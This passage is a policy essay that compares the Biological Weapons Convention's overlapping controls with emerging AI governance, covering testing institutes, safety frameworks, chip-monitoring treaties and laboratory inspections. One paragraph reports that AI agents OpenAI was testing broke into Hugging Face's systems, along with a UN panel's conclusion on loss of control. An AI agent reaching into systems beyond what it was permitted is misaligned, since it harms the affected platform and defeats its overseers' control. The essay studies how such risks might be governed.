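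Congress could extend the rules to the whole market. Scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published in June, and NTI says that major American suppliers have also endorsed legislation. Both chambers have bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. The House bill went to committee at the end of August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). Any bill that has not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced, and NTI hopes for a combined version early in the next Congress.

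Other governments are moving in the same direction. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American requirements could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. This is plausible for companies that sell there, but a supplier with only local customers would have no such incentive.

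### A private group and a state programme

Suppose that a private group wants to make a biological weapon. It has ten members, plenty of money and one trained microbiologist, and lives in a country that enforces its laws reasonably well. Compare it with a government that starts a secret programme in its own institutes:

| Strand | Private group | State programme |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Police can arrest members while they are still preparing | The government controls the police |
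| Export controls | Some foreign purchases need a licence, but goods bought at home may not | Purchases cost more and leave records, but the state can use front companies or make its own equipment |
| DNA screening | A supplier may refuse an order and alert the police | The state can make its own DNA |
| Laboratory rules | Theft is harder, except for a trusted employee | State laboratories already hold the germs legally |
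| Scientific norms | A recruit may refuse to help or report the group | Scientists may defect, at great personal risk |
| Disease surveillance | Doctors may notice an accident or attack | Doctors may notice, but the government can suppress their reports |
| UN investigation | The police would normally investigate first | A team can go only after a suspected attack, and needs access |

A private group is most exposed when it deals with outsiders. It has to get the organism from somewhere, and a supplier, a laboratory or a new recruit could report it. The police need only one good lead, so the group must avoid detection every time. A group that managed this would still have to overcome the lack of practical skill that defeated Aum Shinrikyo. The web of prevention would do least against a lone expert with legitimate access to pathogens, who doesn't need to order anything or recruit anyone.

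The state programme can avoid most of these contacts. Export controls may slow it down, particularly in a country with little industry, but a large country could probably manage without imports. An accident, a suspicious purchase or a defector might reveal it. All three happened in the Soviet and Iraqi cases. Yet the Soviet government blamed the Sverdlovsk outbreak on meat for more than a decade, and no outside body could make it open the plant.

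### Whether the web can replace verification

The inspection talks failed, and the web of prevention only partly makes up for the lack of inspectors. It is a reasonable substitute against private groups, which inspectors of declared sites would rarely have found anyway, but a poor one against states, because most of the web relies on each government to police its own territory. A government with excellent criminal laws and well-run laboratories could still have a secret programme, and a government without one could not use the web to prove it.

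Dando and Whitby (2025), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, conclude that two decades "have been wasted" because the Biological Weapons Convention remains a weak part of the web. Their criticism is close to Pearson's original idea, which put verifiable arms control first. It probably undervalues what governments and companies achieved in other parts of the web during those years, but better screening of DNA orders does not resolve an accusation that a military institute is violating the treaty.

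Defenders of the web can rightly reply that inspectors could not have certified compliance with certainty either. UNSCOM failed to establish that Iraq had no weapons left, even with powers that no government would accept voluntarily. But inspectors could at least have looked into Russia's 2022 accusation about Ukrainian laboratories. The web provided no investigators for this, because the Secretary-General's mechanism covers only alleged use.

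Another defence of using overlapping controls in place of inspection is that private groups are now a greater danger than states. The record so far does not support this, since states have run by far the largest programmes. But it could become true as biology gets cheaper, and the damage from an infectious agent would not depend on the size of the group that released it.

A better argument is that protection against disease makes biological weapons less worth having. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness as well as for screening. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a US strategy for prevention, detection, attribution and response. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, such measures lower G, the gain from successful cheating, and so reduce the monitoring a treaty needs. They also help against natural epidemics, which makes them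 worth paying for even if no one attacks. They would do less against the small doses of toxin that security services use for assassination.

Defenders can also point out that the web of prevention grows without unanimous consent. Russia blocked new bodies for the Convention in December 2024, but it could not stop the United States from regulating DNA suppliers or the Australia Group from updating its lists. But countries outside a group may see its rules as a way of holding them back, as the Convention's long dispute over exports shows. Western governments relied on these controls partly because the Convention had no inspectors, and the resentment the controls caused has made it harder to agree on inspectors.

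## Whether overlapping controls could govern AI

Governments and companies are building a similar set of overlapping controls for AI, again without a central plan. As of late 2026, most of the biological controls have a rough AI counterpart, but fewer of the AI controls are binding.

| Biological control | Nearest AI counterpart | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| National criminal law | The EU's AI Act; laws in California, New York and China | Yes |
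| Security Council Resolution 1540 | None | |
| Australia Group export lists | American controls on chips; Japanese and Dutch controls on chipmaking machines | Yes, for exporters |
| Laboratory biosafety rules | Companies' safety frameworks | Mostly voluntary, though some laws require companies to publish one |
| Screening of DNA orders | Filters on dangerous questions to AI models | Mostly voluntary |
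| Scientists' self-restraint | Companies' decisions to hold models back | Voluntary |
| Disease surveillance | Incident reports to regulators; an OECD database | In some places |
| UN Secretary-General's investigations | None | |

The AI Act is the broadest of these laws, and its strictest duties cover the most capable general-purpose models, including open-weight ones. In announcing a new version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) lists the European rules, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as measures that have begun to make leading developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. None of these laws makes it a crime to build a dangerous model, whereas most countries make it a crime to build a biological weapon. Nothing obliges other governments to pass similar laws.

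An American federal law would cover most of the leading companies. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for one. A month earlier, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) described a confidential draft of Anthropic's proposals to Congress. The draft would allow a model to be blocked only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic has an interest in where Congress sets that threshold, as drug companies had in the rules for biological inspections.

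The filters on AI models work much like DNA screening. Software checks questions and answers for dangerous biology, and the company can lift the filter for researchers it has vetted. In both cases, a refusal achieves little if another supplier will fill the order, and someone running an open-weight model at home doesn't need a supplier.

Self-restraint has the same problem. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But this pause binds only Anthropic, while the biologists' 1974 pause covered nearly a whole field.

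AI incident reporting is patchier than disease surveillance. SB 53, as passed, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, and the AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported to European regulators. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, was tracking AI incidents in 2024 and working on a system for reporting them directly. But while governments must tell the WHO about a dangerous outbreak within a day, they have no general duty to tell an international body about a dangerous AI incident that quickly.

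### Testing institutes and the UN panel

Biological arms control has no close equivalent of the government institutes that test AI models. Britain set up its institute in 2023 and the United States soon followed. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU, but not China, formed an international network. Its members have since run joint exercises to compare their testing methods.

These institutes can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, as the British and American ones did with Kimi K3. To see a closed model before release, they generally need the developer's cooperation, which Özcan and colleagues described in 2025 as voluntary and dependent on the company. They also have no right to enter foreign laboratories. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes China's ambition to build alternative international institutions. If that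 leads to two sets of testers, each side may distrust the other's results.

The UN has a standing scientific panel on AI, which the Convention's members have not managed to create for biology. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, along with a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 independent experts can work quickly because their findings need no approval from the UN. In a preliminary report published on 1 July 2026, the panel warned that by the time the evidence policymakers need is clear, it may be too late to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

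Its first brief on a single topic followed in September and concerned a break-in that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings. The experts concluded that stopping these agents gave no assurance that people could control more capable ones. They recommended adapting practices such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny from aviation, medicine and cyber-security, but warned that these might not be enough.

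The panel's yearly reports cover only non-military AI and may not prescribe policy. The Dialogue is weaker still. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes it as a discussion forum that produces summaries and contributions to other UN processes. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs of the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, saw emerging agreement on AI's promise and on the gaps in computing power, data and skills that keep some countries from sharing in it. Concern over those gaps parallels the argument over Article X. Governments still disagreed on what institutions to build, as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes. They will meet again in New York in May 2027.

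### Safety levels borrowed from the laboratory

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy with a series of AI Safety Levels, which *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes as "Inspired by Biosafety Levels". Level 1 was for models with very basic abilities, such as chess programs. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic began applying level 3 in May 2025, mainly because of chemical and biological risks.

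The principle of matching precautions to danger carried over well to AI. Harmless work can go ahead with few precautions, and a company has to think about safeguards before it needs them. The idea was also easy for other companies to adopt. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 with similar frameworks and says those frameworks helped shape the laws in California, New York and the EU. Biologists' advice from Asilomar similarly became a condition of American research funding.

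Deciding which level applies was harder. Biologists can usually classify a germ by how it spreads and how ill it has made people, but a new AI model has no such record, so developers have to judge it from tests. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Laboratory trials with people give better evidence, but they take so long that stronger models are available before the trials finish.

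Anthropic also left level 4 and above of its AI safety scale largely undefined, hoping to define them later, whereas laboratories that handle Ebola have known for decades what the highest biosafety level requires. For the most demanding security, Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that protection against the most capable government hackers is "currently not possible".

The largest difference is containment. A biosafety level is meant to keep an organism inside a building, whereas AI developers want millions of people to use their models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives users only the answers, so it can still filter those answers, watch for misuse and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model releases the weights too, and loses those controls over copies that others run. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that even well-meaning users can accidentally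 weaken an open-weight model's safeguards when they adapt it. Licence terms are little help, since people in China allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes that the licence forbade.

A careful laboratory also prevents its own leaks whatever its neighbours do, but a careful AI company protects the public much less if a competitor sells the same ability without safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gave this as a reason for a major change in February. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says Anthropic cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. Those measures ask developers for strong arguments that their systems are safe, instead of assigning each system a level.

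Anthropic also promises to follow the industry-wide measures when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. Ostrom would have recognised this as a sensible way to cooperate, but it depends on companies being able to monitor one another, which at present they mostly can't do.

GovAI defends the change, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow. That is reasonable, but it also shows how weakly a voluntary promise binds a company. Anthropic had issued four more versions by July, according to its policy page, and needed no regulator's consent for any of them. A laboratory that found its biosafety rules too expensive could not normally rewrite them itself.

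### One central body or many

Scholars were debating whether a patchwork like this is good enough even before ChatGPT existed. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) drew on the history of trade, environmental and other agreements and found good arguments on both sides. Klein and Patrick more firmly favour a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with none in charge. They think AI needs shared scientific knowledge, common standards, wider access and protection against security threats, and that these tasks call for different groups of members.

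Speed is one reason to govern AI through many bodies rather than one. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, but the trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months. A few like-minded governments can act much sooner. The history of biological controls supports this, because DNA screening and export controls developed while the Convention's members could not agree.

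A better argument for a central body is that it covers the whole field and can notice when rules conflict. Cihon and colleagues give the example of the Montreal Protocol, which encouraged companies to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with others that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to agree on a correction. Attending many separate meetings is also expensive for small countries and charities. But a central body with strict rules may deter the governments that matter most. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

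Overlapping controls can also all leave out the same thing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four controls each miss half of all dangerous AI projects. If their misses are independent, only one project in 16 gets past all four. But if all four exempt military projects, every military project gets past. Existing controls are close to this second case. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, the UN panel's remit is non-military, and companies' frameworks don't bind armies.

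When several bodies cover an issue, governments can take it to whichever one suits them, a practice known as forum-shopping. This can help, as when campaigners left stalled UN talks and got a treaty banning landmines through separate negotiations. It can also favour powerful countries. Rich countries, for example, moved negotiations on intellectual property from a UN trade body to organisations friendlier to them, despite poorer countries' protests. For AI, Klein and Patrick worry that the United States and China will build rival institutions.

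They also give an example of rules spreading from a small group of countries. In 1989 the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force to fight money laundering. It publishes lists of countries with poor controls, and banks then reduce their business there, which gives governments a strong reason to improve them. A similar list for AI could discourage companies from investing in countries with lax rules. It would probably work less well against China, which has its own AI companies and a growing chip industry.

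Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed central institution could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it might achieve little and still block something better. The Convention comes close to fitting this description. A patchwork of controls is more resilient because one can fail while the others keep working.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cihon and colleagues think the case for a central body depends on how well governments design it, and Klein and Patrick say that an effective patchwork needs ways to monitor and verify compliance. For most harms from AI, partial coverage is much better than none, and governments can get it sooner through many bodies than through a central one. Partial coverage is much less adequate where a single gap could be catastrophic.

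### A government that trains a dangerous model in secret

Suppose a government trains a model for cyber-attacks in a military data centre, using chips it bought legally. Its own AI laws won't stop it, because it can exempt itself. Foreign export controls may have limited how many chips it has, and sellers' records might show that it owns more chips than its civilian data centres could use. But a country that makes its own chips leaves fewer such records. Export controls also have a political drawback. Hatz notes that arrangements run by a club of advanced countries can deepen the divide between them and other countries, a complaint also made about the Australia Group.

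If the project needed a private company, the company could refuse, citing its safety framework, and some of its engineers might resign or talk to journalists. But a determined government could use its own staff or compel the company to help. Foreign testing institutes would have no access to the model, though tests of the country's public models would give them a rough idea of what the country could build. The UN panel could publish research on the danger but could not investigate the site. Incident reports would help only if the model escaped or the government used it, and even then investigators might not know where the model came from.

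Overlapping controls are therefore about as weak for AI as they were against the Soviet biological programme. They are weaker in one respect, because AI has no equivalent of the Secretary-General's power to investigate a suspected attack. Their main advantage is that a very large training run is easier to spot from outside than a room full of fermenters. But none of these controls gives another government the right to enter a facility and ask what its chips are being used for.

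### A dangerous model that people have already downloaded

If a company released an open-weight model that gave competent help with making pathogens, and people in a hundred countries downloaded it before anyone noticed, nobody could recall it. Courts could punish people who misused it, and regulators could order websites to take it down. Export controls could do little about machines already in use, although companies that rent out chips could check customers who wanted to run very large models.

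Testing institutes would be most useful in this case because they could also download the model, find out what it can do and warn the people who need to prepare. The UN panel could pass the evidence to governments that have no institute. Incident reports could show how people were misusing the model, much as doctors' reports show how a disease is spreading. Companies' frameworks would come too late for this model, but they could still make developers test the next one properly before releasing it.

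The biological controls would also still apply. Someone with the model's advice would still need a laboratory and either DNA or a germ, which gives others a chance to stop them. Making DNA screening compulsory may therefore do more to reduce the danger from this particular model than any new rule on AI.

Defenders have fewer such opportunities if the model's dangerous skill is hacking. An attacker needs no laboratory or special materials, and may be able to strike from another country within hours. The institutes' warnings would then be useful mainly for the time they gave companies and governments to repair their software.

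## What the biological precedent predicts for an AI agency

An AI agency would be most useful where overlapping controls fail, as they would if a government trained a dangerous model in secret. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention suggests five ways the agency could disappoint its founders. These predictions depend on conditions that may not hold for AI, and evidence could disprove any of the five.

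### Five conditional predictions

If governments write a broad ban on dangerous AI, they will sign it long before they agree on how to verify it. Governments give up little by signing, and nothing if they plan to cheat, but inspections expose their secrets either way. They agreed on the Convention within four years of Britain's first proposal, but 54 years later they still have not agreed on how to verify it. The Chemical Weapons Convention combined a broad ban with inspections, but it took two decades longer to reach. If the United States and China quickly accepted a treaty with both a broad ban on dangerous AI and inspections, that would count against this prediction.

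Companies will resist inspections if inspectors could take away something valuable and the company gains nothing in return. Drug companies were in this position in the 1990s, whereas chemical companies had commercial reasons to cooperate. AI companies have at least as much to lose as drug companies had, but they may also have more to gain. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to experts, no AI company can credibly slow down alone, so companies want a neutral way to verify that their rivals are slowing down too. This prediction would be wrong if the leading developers admitted inspectors chosen by other governments without a law forcing them to.

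An agency that starts without the power to check whether members comply will not gain it later if any member can block a change and no permanent staff can argue for one. The Convention's members have made only small additions since 1975, while the IAEA, which had inspectors and could decide by vote, gained much stronger powers after Iraq deceived it. This prediction would be wrong if an agency that decides by consensus started by collecting reports and later gained inspectors.

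A major power can cheat for years without discovery if the prohibited work looks like permitted work and outsiders have no right to visit. This prediction is hard to test because successful cheating usually leaves no public evidence until a defector talks or a government falls. Governments could test it indirectly by having one team hide a cluster of AI chips and another team look for it. If the searchers nearly always succeeded, governments would have less reason to fear a secret project of that size.

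Accusations will go unresolved if nobody has the right to collect evidence at the accused country's sites. Russia's claims about Ukrainian biological laboratories are still in dispute four years later, whereas IAEA inspectors answered its claim about a Ukrainian dirty bomb within weeks. This prediction would be wrong if an AI agency with no right of entry settled a serious dispute to the satisfaction of uninvolved countries, perhaps with satellite images and records of chip sales.

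### What comparisons between treaties can prove

Wasil and colleagues compared the Convention with the IAEA, the OPCW, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. They say inspections played a crucial part in the success of the nuclear and chemical agreements. They blame the lack of inspections and the reliance on states' own reports for the Convention's failure to detect a Soviet programme that, by their figures, employed over 50,000 people. They conclude that agreements on AI will need effective verification too.

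Their cases also show the limits of verification, since all five involve non-compliance or accusations of it. Russia stopped inspections under New START, the most recent START treaty, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. The IAEA reported that Iran was complying with its 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States withdrew in 2018. When the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, the OPCW called the evidence "insufficiently substantiated" and had not sent inspectors to investigate Russia by the time Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024.

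Inspections did reveal some violations sooner. Other governments knew immediately that Russia had shut out the nuclear inspectors, but they did not learn the scale of the Soviet biological programme for well over a decade.

Five cases are too few to show that inspections caused this difference. Governments accept inspectors more readily where cheating is easy to spot and a visit reveals few other secrets, so the inspected treaties might have worked better than the Convention even without inspections. If the 1972 Convention had included inspections, the Soviet Union might have cancelled its programme, hidden it more carefully or refused to sign.

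Political choice may also have weakened the Convention. The United States rejected the 2001 draft protocol when its allies were ready to accept it, and Russia blocked a much smaller reform in 2024. The lack of inspectors may therefore partly reflect governments' weak commitment, which would have damaged the Convention even with inspectors. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than the one Wasil and colleagues draw, which is that without inspections, governments tend to discover cheating late and wrongly accused countries have trouble clearing themselves.

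Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, doubt that the major powers would accept verified limits on AI. They find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They do not count the Convention as an exception, because nuclear weapons were a better substitute for biological weapons. They say the same pattern explains the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which limited a technology that did not yet work well. The United States withdrew from the treaty once missile defence looked more promising.

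They think the arrangement they call "NPT+", after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, has the strongest precedent. A few leading countries would keep the most advanced AI to themselves, prevent its spread, and agree on norms for using it. They would compensate other countries with access to its benefits, perhaps by letting them use models that run on the leading countries' servers. The leading countries would not have to open their laboratories to inspectors, which makes the plan easier for them to accept.

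Emery-Xu and colleagues have a good explanation of why the Convention was possible, but their claim about precedent would be hard to refute even if it were false, because when a country gives up a weapon, someone can usually name another that does part of the same job. They also list START I and New START as monitored only by national means such as satellites, although both treaties provided for on-site inspections. The nuclear powers have therefore accepted intrusive checks on their most powerful weapons. But those treaties limited how many weapons each side deployed, at a time when an extra warhead was worth little to either. Both sides kept large arsenals and could continue designing new weapons.

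NPT+ also works only if the leading countries keep the technology to themselves. Chinese companies already publish the weights of models that trail the best by a few months, so China, one of the two most important members, would have to stop them. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that preventing the spread of AI does little about the dangers that the leading countries create while racing one another. They think preventing its spread would be enough only if those countries reached a point where taking further risks gained them little.

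They also consider giving one international body a monopoly on the most advanced AI. This idea goes back to the 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American study that found "no prospect of security" in a system based on inspecting national nuclear programmes. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring, but countries would have to trust the body that held it. They conclude that it is too soon to say whether non-proliferation, verified limits or a monopoly is most feasible.

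### How the predictions apply to three designs

An AI agency could confine itself to meetings and reports, verify large training runs by monitoring chips, or inspect models and the laboratories that make them. The table shows how far each prediction applies to each design.

| Prediction | Meetings and reports | Monitoring chips | Inspecting laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments sign a broad ban but cannot verify it | Strongly, if the agency oversees a ban | Weakly, because the limit is a number | Moderately, because rules about research are hard to define |
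| Companies resist inspection | Hardly at all | Moderately | Strongly |
| A weak institution stays weak | Strongly | Moderately, if any member can block a change to the limit | Weakly, if the agency starts with full powers |
| A major power cheats undetected | Strongly | Moderately, and more as training gets cheaper | Moderately, because hidden sites remain |
| Accusations go unresolved | Strongly | Moderately, because inspectors can count chips but may not know what they did | Weakly at sites open to inspectors |

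### An agency that only convenes and reports

The agency Chesterman and Hall want, which would support common standards for testing and incident reporting, is close to this design. Companies have little reason to fear it, and governments could set it up quickly. It could help where countries want the same thing, such as early warning of an AI system that has escaped control. Its reports would be much less useful for showing that a government was keeping a promise it had reason to break.

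Patchy reporting weakens the Convention's yearly exchange of information, but it could matter less for AI because so few countries have leading developers. Reports from the United States and China would be more useful than reports from a hundred other countries, though the agency would still have no way to check them.

The founders could make it easier for an AI agency to grow. They could let a majority of members decide matters that impose no obligations on countries that object, such as creating a scientific panel. They could also hire permanent technical staff with the right to question governments, and set a date for considering inspections. The Convention's history suggests taking these steps at the start, because under a consensus rule any member that benefits from a weak agency can block them later.

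### The capability limits that OpenAI proposed

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who had called in 2023 for something like an IAEA, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grew.

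Jakub Pachocki had already suggested pretraining loss as a measure, which developers often express as perplexity. A perplexity of ten means that the model's uncertainty about what comes next in a text is, on average, equal to a choice among ten equally likely continuations. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so under a limit, companies would promise not to go below a set perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

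Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they helped competitors see how far OpenAI had got. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. Kaplan then published Anthropic's figures. These disclosures are some evidence against the prediction that companies with valuable secrets will resist scrutiny. But each company chose what to reveal, which is much easier to accept than letting an inspector choose what to examine.

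Kaplan also objects that perplexity is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which it does not capture. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, ability still rose 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behaved the same way, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Companies would also put more effort into the unrestricted methods, so the slowdown might be smaller.

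A voluntary limit of this kind would have the same weakness as the Convention's yearly reports, because outsiders could not tell whether a company's figures were true. Checking them would require access to the model as it was before its later training. To turn the proposal into a verified treaty, governments would therefore have to send inspectors into laboratories, the step that companies and governments are most likely to resist.

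### An agency that verifies large training runs

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California wrote one of the most detailed plans for monitoring chips, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Training some models that anyone can already download took more operations than the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on that scale.

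Because this treaty would limit something inspectors can measure, it would avoid much of the Convention's trouble with judging intent. Companies would also have less to fear from an inspector who counted chips than from one who read their code. If one country accused another of running a secret data centre, inspectors could visit the site and count its chips.

Undetected cheating remains a serious problem because training keeps getting cheaper. The draft would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside monitored sites. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵:

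- Today, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take them about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years.
- If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, an equally capable model would need only 2.8 × 10²² operations after two years. The same 16 chips could perform those in about 50 days.

This is close to a worst case, because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. But it explains why the draft would also restrict research into better algorithms. It would enforce these restrictions partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then face the old difficulty of judging what scientists are working towards, because they would have to decide whether a piece of research was likely to lead towards superintelligence.

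The agency would also need to be able to lower its limits quickly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends that a panel of experts revise them regularly, and notes that the European Commission can already update the AI Act's thresholds without the full approval of the European Parliament. The draft treaty would put the United States and China in charge of an Executive Council and let a small number of countries approve changes. That should be faster than reaching consensus among 189 members, but either country could block a decision if the council required both to agree.

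The draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI and risk exposing sensitive information. The draft's technical plan is much stronger than anything VEREX had for biology. But the United States and China would still have to want the treaty, and both value advanced AI far more than American officials valued germ weapons in 1969.

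### An agency that inspects models and laboratories

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection" to enforce rules that counting chips can't verify, such as rules against letting AI systems design their successors with little human supervision. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could visit offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of what the chips were doing, but they could not change anything. Companies already keep most of these records for their own use, so the inspectors would need no new technology. Governments would still have to track chips to find projects outside the inspected companies.

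The commentary answers the objection that companies would lose their secrets by arguing that they are already losing them. Employees move between companies, hackers break in, and governments can bribe or threaten staff. This is a fair point about companies with poor security, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a spy who steals part of a company's code does less damage than a foreign inspector who is allowed to read all of it. The argument would also get weaker as security improved, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November partly to protect its weights better.

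AI Frontiers also compares the plan with the inspections in which the United States and Russia counted each other's nuclear warheads. Those inspectors learned how many warheads a missile carried but could not study the design, whereas an inspector who reads an AI company's code sees how the product works. The visits that drug companies feared in the 1990s are a closer comparison, so the prediction that companies will resist applies fully.

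Governments are likely to resist too. Chatham House says that China cannot accept giving outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home. The commentary argues that mass unemployment, terrorism or out-of-control AI systems would frighten both governments enough to change their minds. This could happen, but a plan that depends on such a crisis is more useful as preparation for an emergency than as a proposal for next year.

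It would be easier to start with auditors who work for a company's own government. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that American companies might have to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that others can examine. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including building more capable models. Independent auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check these shares.

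*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. It finds that even the best outside assessments today use too little of companies' private information. National audits could help fix this, and they would provide the practical trials that biological negotiators lacked. Trials at a few American and Chinese companies would show whether auditors could catch deliberate violations without leaking secrets. An international agency could borrow the methods that worked, and governments would learn which ones failed before writing a treaty that relied on them.

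### Modest aims or verification from the start

Some analysts would rather use existing treaties and institutions than create new ones for AI. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, calls proposals for an international agreement on AI premature. He argues that arms control followed the Cuban Missile Crisis because leaders on both sides had felt the same danger, while China seems to think it can manage AI's risks without pausing development. He also doubts that anyone understands AI well enough to set limits that would last. He would amend existing treaties, including the Convention, and thinks the world may never need a treaty specifically for AI. Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers, add that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical work through existing institutions.

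The biological precedent partly supports this view, since export controls and DNA screening grew without any agreement on inspections. But the Convention is poorly suited to making new rules on AI because its members can strengthen it only by consensus.

Supporters of built-in verification draw the opposite lesson. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that enforcing rules without verification encourages secret evasion. Soviet cheating on the Convention did the United States little harm because the country still had nuclear weapons. A country that honoured an unverified limit on AI while its rival cheated could suffer much more. However, demanding inspections from the start may prevent any agreement.

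The two views conflict less if the first agreement is narrow. An agency can safely rely on governments' promises not to do things they don't want to do, such as letting AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. A limit on something valuable, such as large training runs, needs inspectors from the beginning, but they could start with a few declared data centres. Nuclear safeguards grew in this way, starting with research reactors. They are only one example, but they are a more encouraging precedent than the Convention.

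Chatham House suggests that lasting governance of AI may come only after a crisis. If so, inspectors who had already practised on a few data centres could propose stronger methods while governments were still alarmed, as the IAEA's staff did after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme.
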